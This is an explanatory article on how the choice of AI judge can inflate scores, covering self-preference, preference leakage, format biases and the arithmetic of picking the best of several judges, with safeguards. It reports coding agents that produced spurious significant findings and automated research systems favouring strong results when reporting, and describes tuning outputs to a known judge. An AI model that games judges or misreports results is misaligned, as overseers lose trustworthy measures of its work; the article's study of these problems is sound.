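# Evaluator shopping: how the choice of AI judge can corrupt an evaluation, and how to prevent it

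## What it means to choose an AI judge strategically

An AI judge is an AI model that scores, ranks or picks between outputs, usually those of other AI models. It is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it follows written instructions about what counts as good. "Grader" and "evaluator" mean the same thing as "judge", and the candidate is the model, answer or debater being judged. Developers and researchers use AI judges because having people read thousands of free-form answers is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes an answer good.

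Some AI judges are lenient and others strict, and many give extra credit to particular styles or to particular models. Evaluator shopping means choosing a judge, or choosing which judge's verdict to report, because it favours one's own side. It can produce a better score without better work. The name echoes "forum shopping", the legal term for filing a case in whichever court seems most likely to rule for the client. Unlike a lawyer choosing a court, someone choosing an AI judge can try out a dozen in an afternoon, for very little money, before anyone else hears of it.

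### Scoring one answer and comparing two

Most papers call the method "LLM-as-a-judge", which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defined broadly enough to take in the evaluation of "objects, actions, or decisions". Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function:

R = P_θ(X_n, C)

Here X_n stands for the n items being judged, C for the context (instructions, criteria, any worked examples) and P_θ for a language model with parameters θ. R is the verdict, which may be a number, a label, a ranking or a written opinion. Whoever sets up the evaluation can change the model or the context, and the verdict may then change even if the candidate has not. They are therefore choosing a judge configuration, which consists of the judge model, its prompt, its rating scale and its decoding settings, which control how random the model's wording is.

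In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single answer. In pairwise judging, it decides which of two answers is better, and with more than two, it ranks a list. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a pointwise prompt and a pairwise prompt. The pointwise prompt asks the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then give only a whole number from 0 to 100, with no explanation. The pairwise prompt shows the judge two responses to the same question and asks for a verdict of A, B or a tie, along with a confidence rating.

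Under pointwise scoring, a lenient judge raises every candidate's score, which helps anyone who has to clear a pass mark or whose rivals were scored by a stricter judge. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search systems, therefore recommends using the same judge model, prompt and settings for all systems in a comparison. Under pairwise judging, leniency gives neither side an advantage, because one side's win is the other side's loss. A preference for one candidate's style or origin matters there, and using the same judge for everyone does not remove it.

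### Reward models

A reward model is a model that developers train to give an output a number that stands for its quality, so that they can use the number to train or select other models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe. People see two answers to one question and mark the one they prefer. The developers then adjust the reward model until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher number. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores r₁ and r₂ into the probability that the first answer wins:

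P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Only the difference matters, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a 12 from one reward model does not indicate a better answer than a 2 from another.

An ordinary language model can act as a judge without such training. It needs only a prompt, and replacing one judge with another can be as simple as editing a line of text. The boundary between reward models and prompted judges has also blurred. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish reward models that output only a number from "generative" ones, which write a critique and derive the number from it, much as a prompted judge would. They describe three uses for reward models: choosing the best of several answers, filtering machine-made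 examples before a model learns from them, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts by reinforcing whatever scored well.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses the same score, built from a list of yes-or-no criteria, as both a judge's verdict and a training reward. For training, the method subtracts the average score of a group of answers to the same question and divides by the spread of their scores. If a judge added five points to every answer, the subtraction would cancel them out, but a judge that added five points only to long answers would teach the model to write long answers. The choice of judge in training therefore has a lasting effect on the model.

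### Who gets to choose

AI judges are most visible in benchmarks, the standard tests people use to compare models. The benchmark's author usually picks the judge, and later users inherit it. Some pairwise benchmarks also require choosing an anchor, a single opponent against which every model is compared. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two popular benchmarks, use an anchor because the number of pairs grows quickly when every model is compared with every other (20 models make 190 pairs). *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 anchors and found that the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

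In safety tests, a judge often decides whether a model gave the harmful help requested in a "jailbreak", a prompt built to get past the model's refusals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) collects cases in which changing the judge changed which model looked easiest to break. A company that tests its own model may also choose the judge.

Developers also choose judges for internal work that outsiders don't see. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Judges Matters* that AI judges now help select training data and support decisions during development, as well as ranking finished models. In debate, where two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, a debater that could choose the judge, or knew in advance which judge it would face, could tailor its arguments to that judge.

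Academic researchers have about as much freedom as anyone in choosing an AI judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that no standards exist for designing AI judges and that researchers typically choose a prompt, a rating scale and a model by intuition. It cites an analysis which found that under 8% of language-generation studies with an AI judge explicitly validated the judge against human judgement, so readers rarely get an independent check on the result.

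The choice of judge can now fall to an AI agent that runs its own experiments. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, where a sound test would do so about 5% of the time. This is indirect evidence, because the agents were choosing among statistical analyses and no AI judge was involved, but an agent that can freely choose its judge has the same kind of latitude. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that carry out research from idea to finished paper. Both systems decided which experiments to report by a rule that systematically favoured strong results on the test data. But neither showed signs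 of deliberately reporting only flattering metrics, and both passed over benchmarks on which their own methods happened to do well.

### Picking, selective reporting and tuning

People often use one name for three tactics. Suppose a small company, Larch, sells a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. Three AI judges are available, A, B and C. On a fixed set of questions, they give Larch's chatbot 70, 74 and 81 out of 100, an average of 75. The chatbot's answers are the same each time, so the differences in score come entirely from the judges.

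Larch can profit from this without running any of the judges. If published comparisons show that C marks high, Larch can name C in its contract with a customer and expect a score near 81 where an average judge would give 75. Picking a judge for its known tendencies works only to the extent that differences between judges persist from one evaluation to the next. The usual measure of these differences is the judge offset, how far a judge's average score lies above or below the average of a stated group of judges. The safeguard is to draw the judge at random from a pool or have someone with no stake in the result choose it.

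Now suppose Larch knows nothing about the judges. It runs all three, each with two versions of the prompt, gets 68, 70, 74, 77, 81 and 84, and publishes only the 84. This is selective reporting. It would raise the published score even if no judge were consistently biased, because some of the six noisy scores will be high by chance and Larch keeps the highest. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes an imaginary nutrition researcher who does the same with a model that reads food diaries, rewording the prompt and changing the settings until the hoped-for effect appears. Anyone who reruns the published configuration may well get the published result, so the finding looks reproducible. The safeguard is to register every configuration in advance and report all the results, as *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) recommends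 for models that label research data.

Or the customer may have already chosen judge B. Larch notices that B gives higher scores to answers with headings and a closing list of caveats, so it adds both to its chatbot's answers, and B's score rises from 74 to 82. Judges A and C still give 70 and 81. Larch has tuned its output to a fixed judge. This is judge overfitting, an improvement under one judge that does not appear under other judges or against ground truth (answers known to be right). If the scores from A and C had also risen, the chatbot would more likely have improved. The safeguard is a held-out judge, which is used only to check the result and plays no part in developing the chatbot.

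Confusing the three is risky because a defence against one may not prevent the others. Larch could publicly commit to judge C a year ahead, report every score honestly, and still have picked the lenient judge. Drawing the judge at random prevents that, but if Larch can ask for a second draw whenever the first gives a disappointing score, it can still report selectively. And if an impartial body appoints the judge and announces it early, Larch has time to tune for that judge.

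### Harm without bad intent

Choosing an AI judge for convenience can distort a result as much as choosing one strategically. An AI developer's obvious choice is its own model, which is at hand, cheap to run and keeps unreleased work in-house, but using it introduces a bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, even when those answers were among the weakest. This is self-preference, the extra support a judge gives its own outputs beyond what their quality earns. Awuni and colleagues found a related but milder bias, family preference. No judge in their experiment saw its own writing, but judges from all four model families gave extra support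 to candidates from their own family.

Outside the AI companies, the same thing can happen by habit. Ansari and colleagues cite a review in which OpenAI's models were the most popular judges in medical benchmarking. Their popularity doesn't show why researchers chose them, but it means that OpenAI's candidates will often be judged by a model from their own family. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on matching models to particular applications, advises using a judge from a different family whenever the comparison is between vendors. The paper's own chatbot test used a judge from the same family as one of the compared models. The paper lists this among its limitations, which someone looking for a favourable judge would be unlikely to do.

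Researchers can also report selectively without meaning to, by revising an experiment until the numbers look sensible and then stopping. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that researchers routinely revise prompts and try several models while they build an experiment, that each extra trial takes seconds and costs pennies, and that the published paper usually doesn't mention the abandoned trials.

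The choice of judge matters more in some evaluations than in others. In *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark that measures how accurately models complete tasks with software tools, changing the judge did not change the overall ranking. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas, changing the judge often reordered the models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the same pattern within a single study, where design choices mattered more as the task became more subjective. The choice of judge therefore deserves more suspicion in an evaluation of taste, tone or helpfulness than in one with checkable answers.

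Someone who runs an evaluation with an AI judge, or has to decide whether to believe one, has these questions to answer:

1. How far apart are the available judges, in leniency and in what they favour?
2. How many points could a party gain by choosing freely among them?
3. Does a published result look like the best of many unreported configurations?
4. Has the candidate improved, or has it only come to suit a judge known in advance?
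5. If two AI systems are debating, who chooses the judge, and what do the debaters know about it?
6. What happened in courts, credit ratings and auditing when parties could choose who judged them?
7. Would a random draw, a rotation or a panel of several judges remove the advantage, and at what price?
8. What must the evaluator fix in advance, and which results must it publish?
9. When an AI company tests its own model, who appoints the grader?
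10. Which of these safeguards have evidence behind them, and which rest on argument alone?

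## Measuring how AI judges differ

A candidate's score under one judge may reflect that judge's leniency, its stylistic preferences or a bias toward models from its own family. To separate these causes, an evaluator needs a fully crossed design, in which every judge scores every candidate on the same questions. In pairwise judging, each judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed, because some judges tend to pick whichever answer comes first. The evaluator records the results in a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate.

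### Separating family preference from quality

Awuni and colleagues built such a table for four families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download): Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared all six pairings of the families on 194 questions, in both orders, which makes 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The average support that judge j gave candidate family c is P(j,c), which is the sum of four parts:

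P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average. The judge effect a_j is how generous the judge is to all candidates, and the candidate effect b_c is how well the candidate does with the whole panel. The interaction γ_jc is the extra support this judge gives this candidate beyond these three terms. Family preference is the interaction in the cells where judge and candidate belong to the same family. In pairwise judging, leniency cancels out, so the judge effect is zero and each judge's row averages 0.5.

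The obvious way to look for bias is to read along a row and ask whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen more than it supports the other families. It does, by 0.620 to an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gives Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair. But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst, and a judge that prefers good answers will prefer Qwen's whatever its own family. In symbols, the row comparison gives

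P(f,f) − average of P(f,c) over the other families c = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

The row comparison still includes the candidate effect b_f. (The 4/3 appears because the four candidate effects sum to zero, so the other three average −b_f/3.) Across the four families, the row comparison had a 0.95 correlation with the candidates' ability, so it mostly measured quality.

The remedy is to read down a column, which compares judges on the same candidate. The candidate effect then cancels, leaving only (4/3)γ_ff. The Gemma judge gave Gemma's answers 0.543, and the other three judges gave them an average of 0.459. The difference, 0.084, is Gemma's lift, meaning its answers won 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other three on average.

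| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three | Lift (down the column) | Row comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

(Llama's lift differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.) All four lifts are positive, and Yi, which showed no bias in the row comparison, has as large a lift as Qwen. The average lift is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval leaderboard was 1.09 points, although lifts and leaderboard win rates are not quite the same quantity.

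The panel's view of quality comes from the same judges whose bias is in question, so Awuni and colleagues had people label 400 pairs without knowing which model wrote what. Two annotators agreed on 266 of them. When they added the human verdicts to the statistical model as a measure of quality, the same-family coefficient did not shrink (it went from 0.370 to 0.382). The annotators' agreement was only moderate, so the labels could have missed small differences in quality.

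The same-family lift may come from familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so evaluators can measure how predictable a text is to a judge. Per token, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it as text from other families. Adding predictability to the statistical model cut the same-family coefficient by 61%. Familiarity may still not be the cause, because something else about a text could make it both more predictable and more highly rated. Evaluators can nevertheless record predictability as a warning sign, at least for judges whose developers expose these probabilities.

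The average lift was positive in all 72 ways of running the analysis, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The result also comes from fairly old models and open-ended questions in English.

### Leniency and rating scales

When judges give scores instead of picking winners, the judge effect no longer vanishes. Suppose that judges A, B and C, who scored Larch's chatbot earlier, also score two of its rivals:

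| Judge | Larch | First rival | Second rival | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 65 | 75 | 70 |
| B | 74 | 69 | 79 | 74 |
| C | 81 | 73 | 80 | 78 |
| Candidate's average | 75 | 69 | 78 | 74 |

C gives Larch 81, which is 6 points more than the average judge does (75). Of those 6 points, 4 are C's judge offset (78 − 74), which applies to every candidate, and the other 2 are specific to Larch. In general, the part specific to a candidate is the judge's score for that candidate, minus the judge's average and the candidate's average, plus the overall average. Here that is 81 − 78 − 75 + 74 = 2. Larch's scores alone would not be enough to separate the 4 points from the 2.

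To measure leniency, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten recent models mark answers to 600 hard exam questions right or wrong, given the correct answers. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average. They differed much more in the kind of mistake they made than in accuracy. Passing a wrong answer accounted for 97.2% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors and 41.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. This gap is the source of the paper's headline finding that changing the judge model can move leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points.

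That number is a share of errors, and errors were rare. Based on the published error counts, Gemini 3.7 Flash would pass about 6 percentage points more answers than GPT-5.6 Terra, not 56. Six points can still decide whether a company clears a pass mark. A longer, more detailed prompt made judges stricter, cutting the share of errors that were false passes from 81.3% to 52.4%. By the same arithmetic, that lowers the pass rate by about 2 percentage points. Telling the models to reason less changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

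All 600 answers came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most lenient judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, is from the same developer. With only one candidate, we can't tell whether this judge scores all models leniently or only those from its own developer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff raise the possibility of such favoritism. Testing judges from one developer on answers from several developers' models would show whether it exists.

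A judge's scores also depend on the rating scale. In a second experiment, the same ten models rated sentences for toxicity on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. After conversion to the 1-to-7 scale, changing only the scale moved a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the largest shift was 0.29. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treat 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and hateful, so a harmless sentence that should get −3 gets something closer to 0. Longer prompts that explained each score reduced the problem. An evaluator who compares judges should therefore give them all the same scale, preferably one not centred on zero.

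### Position, formatting and length

In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Indecision alone can't produce rates this high. A judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p, independently each time, contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q names different winners with probability q² + (1 − q)², and Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88. Averaging the two orders turns these reversals into ties, which removes the effect of position. It also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs, so the published lifts may be too low.

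A judge can show almost no position bias on identical answers and still be swayed by order when the answers differ. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports almost no position bias in five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, but the test used two identical answers, so a judge could declare a tie. On real pairs of answers, Soumik recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagreed, and Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with ties on 32.8% of pairs.

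Formatting had a larger effect in the same experiments. Soumik showed judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and bullet points. Bias was measured as the share of pairs in which a judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Markdown may be easier to read, so two people judged 30 of the pairs for comparison. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap between the people and those four judges is wide.

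Judges differ even in whether they prefer longer or shorter answers. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models leaned towards the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. A company with a wordy chatbot could therefore expect a better score with Llama 3.3 as the judge than with Claude Sonnet 4.

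However, a crossed design cannot detect biases that all the judges share, because it compares judges only with each other. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of how verbose a model was correlated with the raw length of its responses at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Adding more AI judges would not have revealed this difference.

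### Why two studies disagree about self-preference

Ansari and colleagues, whose eight judges all ranked their own medical answers higher than the other judges did, measured self-preference in three ways. The first is the number of places by which a judge ranks its own answer above where the other judges rank that same answer. The second makes the same comparison with scores from 0 to 5. The third is the share of rival answers that the judge ranks below its own. The results for four of the judges show how far these measures can diverge:

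| Judge | Extra places for its own answer | Extra points for its own answer | Share of rivals ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gives its own answers fewer points than other judges give them, but measured by places it is among the most biased of the eight judges. The likeliest explanation is that it marks strictly, giving low scores even to its own answers, which it ranks near the top. The points measure therefore mixes self-preference with leniency. The share of rivals beaten has the same fault as Awuni and colleagues' row comparison, since it rises with the quality of the judge's own answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly all its rivals, but the other judges ranked it there too. Comparing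 the places that different judges give the same answer avoids both problems, because the answer's quality is fixed and every judge has the same eight places to give out, so none can be generous overall. On this measure, the eight judges' self-preference ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places, with an average of 1.22.

Hiding who wrote each answer does not stop judges from favoring their own. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the average bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Physicians had not yet checked the answers, so some judges may have been right to rank their own higher.

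*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored all 300 selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Adjusting for each judge's severity and the general quality of each model's selections left a self-preference of 0.181 points on a 7-point scale. Also excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks reduced it to 0.003.

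Removing those two judges is defensible. A judge that can barely tell good work from bad will overrate weak work, and if its own work is weak, the result looks like self-preference. For answers that can be right or wrong, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for wrong answers from a similarly able model. If the rates are the same, the votes reflect uncertainty rather than bias. According to Chae and colleagues, that paper attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to such uncertainty.

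Quality control alone can't explain the disagreement, because Ansari and colleagues also held quality fixed by comparing judges on the same answer. The more important difference is probably in what the judges read. The medical answers were full texts, each with its author's phrasing, layout and habits of argument, whereas the story selections consisted of sentences that someone else had written. Each model still had recognisable tastes (a simple classifier named the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance), but judges did not favour their own selections on average. This fits the idea that judges respond to familiar writing. An easy test would be to have a neutral model rewrite the medical answers in a uniform style and then have the judges rank them again.

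Judges can also differ widely even when their average effect is near zero. When Chae and colleagues let the effect vary from judge to judge, the average was still not significant, but individual judges varied considerably around it. This variation matters because someone shopping for a judge needs only one that favors the result they want.

In the second half of their study, telling a judge that a selection was "your own" instead of another model's raised the score the judge gave it by 0.43 points on average, whether or not the label was true. Evaluators should therefore keep authorship labels out of the prompt, though this won't remove a judge's preference for familiar text.

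### Preference leakage

A judge may favour a candidate from a different developer if the candidate was trained on text the judge wrote. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a larger model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that the student can pick up stylistic habits that a judge related to the larger model then rewards. They call this preference leakage.

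They had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of a small model, the students, on each teacher's answers. Then they compared the students in pairs, with the teachers as judges. For each student in a pair, they calculated the percentage by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under the pair's two teachers. The leakage score is the average of the two students' percentages. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%, which is a relative difference, not a difference in percentage points.

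For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| One trained from the other or on its outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

There was almost no leakage between the students of GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two judges rate answers similarly. The models date from 2024, so the exact scores may not hold for current models.

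When asked to recognise their students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of which student wrote them. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

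Preference leakage is harder to rule out than family preference because developers seldom disclose the sources of their training data. A customer who checks only that the judge and the candidate come from different developers will miss it. It can still show up in a crossed table as an unexplained increase in one candidate's score under one judge.

### A measuring procedure

The following steps produce a judge offset for every judge and a lift for every pairing of judge and candidate.

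1. Collect one answer from each candidate to each question, and keep these answers fixed throughout. Include candidates from at least three developers. By Ansari and colleagues' calculation, about 120 questions are enough to detect a small-to-medium difference in score.
2. Choose judges from the same developers and at least one other. Give them all the same prompt and rating scale, and remove the candidates' names.
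3. Have every judge assess every candidate on every question. For pairs, run both orders and average the results; for lists, shuffle the order each time.
4. Decide in advance when to drop a judge. Reasonable grounds are a reversal rate above 50%, or scores that nearly all fall on one or two values. Report the results with and without the dropped judges, since two of them made all the difference to Chae and colleagues' estimate.
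5. For scores, subtract the average of all judges from each judge's average. This is the judge offset.
6. For pairwise verdicts, compare the support a candidate gets from one judge with its average support from the others. For scores, use the rule from the Larch example: cell, minus judge's average, minus candidate's average, plus overall average. Don't mix the two results, because they are on different scales.
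7. Draw a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculate everything. Do this a thousand times or more. If a lift changes sign in more than a few per cent of the draws, treat it as unproven.
8. Where a lift is large, have a neutral model rewrite the answers in one plain style and judge them again. If the lift shrinks, the judge was probably responding to style. Ask the candidate's developer which models wrote its training data.
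9. Have at least two people label a blind sample of the answers, or use questions with known answers. Allow for disagreement: Awuni and colleagues' annotators reached the same verdict on only two thirds of their sample.

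## Calculating how much a free choice of judge can raise a score

An evaluator who has measured how much judges' scores differ can also calculate how much choosing among the judges can raise a score. Suppose a developer tries K judges on the same answers and keeps the highest score. Let s be the standard deviation of different judges' scores for these answers, roughly the distance between a typical judge's score and the average. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve), the highest is expected to exceed the average by m × s, where m depends only on K.

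### The best of K judges

With two judges, the higher score equals the midpoint of the two scores plus half the distance between them. The difference between two independent normal scores, each with standard deviation s, is also normal, with standard deviation s√2. Its average absolute value is s√2 × √(2/π) = 2s/√π. Half of that, s/√π or about 0.56s, is the average gain from taking the higher score, so the multiplier for two judges is about 0.56. With K judges, if one judge's score falls below x with probability F(x), all K scores, and therefore the highest, fall below x with probability F(x)^K. Numerical integration over that distribution gives the average highest score.

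| Judges tried (K) | Average gain from keeping the best score | Chance that a candidate whose average is s below the pass mark gets a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85s | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 82% |
| 20 | 1.87s | 97% |

The right-hand column shows the chance that at least one of K judges passes a candidate that ought to fail. A randomly drawn judge would pass it 16% of the time, so the chance is 1 − 0.84^K. Choosing the most favorable of five judges raises the score by an average of 1.16s, and choosing from ten adds only another 0.38s. Trying five judges is cheap. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, collected 60,000 verdicts from five judges for about $157.

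These multipliers come from a standard result in statistics. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, applied them to business decisions. A manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is usually one that erred upwards.

In the Larch example, judges A, B and C gave the chatbot 70, 74 and 81. The standard deviation (dividing by K − 1) is 5.6, so the formula gives an average gain of 0.85 × 5.6 = 4.7 points from a free choice of judge. The actual gain was 6 points, because the highest score was 81 and the average was 75. A difference of this size between the formula and the actual gain is normal, since the formula gives an average over many sets of three judges.

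Sometimes s is calculated from each judge's error against human scores instead. Judges can share an error, and choosing among them gains nothing from the shared part. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two estimates, each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. At least one estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always match, in which case picking the higher estimate gains nothing.

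In general, if the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the shared part has variance rs² and the part peculiar to each judge has variance (1 − r)s². Only the second part is open to choice, so the gain becomes

m × s × √(1 − r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a realistic value for r. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors, measured against the majority view of 100 people, had an average correlation of 0.39. The square root of 1 − 0.39 is 0.78, so correlation this strong would remove about a fifth of the gain. Kohli measured errors on single items, and errors in average scores may have a different correlation. An evaluator who calculated s from the spread between judges on one candidate, as in the Larch example, should skip this adjustment, because that spread already leaves out the shared error.

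### Who chooses, and for whom

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of rotating judges. Five models answered the same questions, and each then judged all five sets of answers, including its own. The resulting scores also show how much a free choice of judge could have raised a model's score. The scores below are for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on general topics, on a scale from 1 to 10. The panel mean is the average over all five judges.

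| Candidate | Qwen judge | Llama judge | GPT judge | Gemini judge | Claude judge | Panel mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

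The formula is fairly accurate here. From the spread in each row, it predicts that a free choice among the five judges would raise a model's score by 0.93 points on average, and the actual average is 1.05. Even a choice between two typical judges would raise the score of one of the three leading models by about 0.4 points, and the panel means of those three models are within 0.14 points of each other.

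What the choice does to the ranking depends on the rule:

| Who chooses the judge | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Llama | Qwen | Qwen's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (panel mean) | 8.75 | 8.72 | 8.61 | 7.87 | 7.13 | Last |
| Each developer, for its own model | 9.88 | 9.71 | 9.62 | 8.71 | 8.39 | Last |
| Qwen's developer, for Qwen only | 8.75 | 8.72 | 8.61 | 7.87 | 8.39 | Fourth |
| Qwen's developer, for all five models | 8.02 | 7.91 | 7.96 | 7.87 | 8.02 | Tied for first |

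If every developer picks the judge that scores its own model highest, all five scores rise by 0.84 to 1.26 points and the order stays the same. The gains are similar because the same two judges, Gemini and Llama, give nearly every model high scores. But the order depends on every developer doing this. If Gemini's developer alone accepted the panel mean, its model would drop from first place to third.

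If only Qwen's developer can choose a judge, it chooses the Llama judge, which gives Qwen a score of 8.39 and moves it past Llama's panel mean of 7.87. A model in a closer contest gains more from the same privilege. GPT would have taken first place if only its developer had been able to choose, and so would Claude.

When Qwen's developer picks one judge for every model, its best choice changes from the Llama judge to the Qwen judge. Under the Llama judge, Qwen scores 1.26 points above its panel mean, but 0.57 of those points are the judge's offset, which cancels when every model has the same judge. Only the other 0.69 points, which are specific to Qwen, can improve its place. This specific part is largest under the Qwen judge, at 1.15 points, although that judge is slightly stricter than average. With the Qwen judge, Qwen would score 8.02 instead of 8.39 but move from last place to a tie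 for first.

The Qwen judge suits a weak model because it hardly distinguishes between the candidates. Its five scores span 0.15 points, while the Claude judge's span 2.69. The exact tie disappeared when Zhu and colleagues counted ten answers to each question, which put Gemini alone in first place. Even then, the Qwen judge's ranking had a correlation of only 0.30 with the panel's.

The judges' biases are the same in every row of the second table, but changing the rule for choosing judges moves Qwen from last place to a tie for first. An evaluator therefore needs to know not only the size of the biases but also who may choose the judge, and whether the choice applies to one candidate or to all of them.

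Collecting more answers to each question does not remove the effect of the choice of judge. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew one judge at random to score all five models on MT-Bench, and the judge's top model differed from the panel's about half the time, whether there were five answers to each question or 50. More answers reduce random error but not the judge's bias.

A developer that chooses a judge by reputation, without first seeing scores on the new test, gains less. The gain from the formula must then be multiplied by the correlation between the judges' scores on the earlier test and on the new one. The five judges' offsets on MT-Bench have a correlation of about 0.5 with their offsets on MindEval, the other test in the study, so choosing by reputation would raise the score roughly half as much as choosing after a trial run. Reputation can also mislead, as with the Gemini judge, which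 was the most lenient on MT-Bench, at 0.77 points above average, but slightly stricter than average on MindEval.

### Biased scores from unbiased judges

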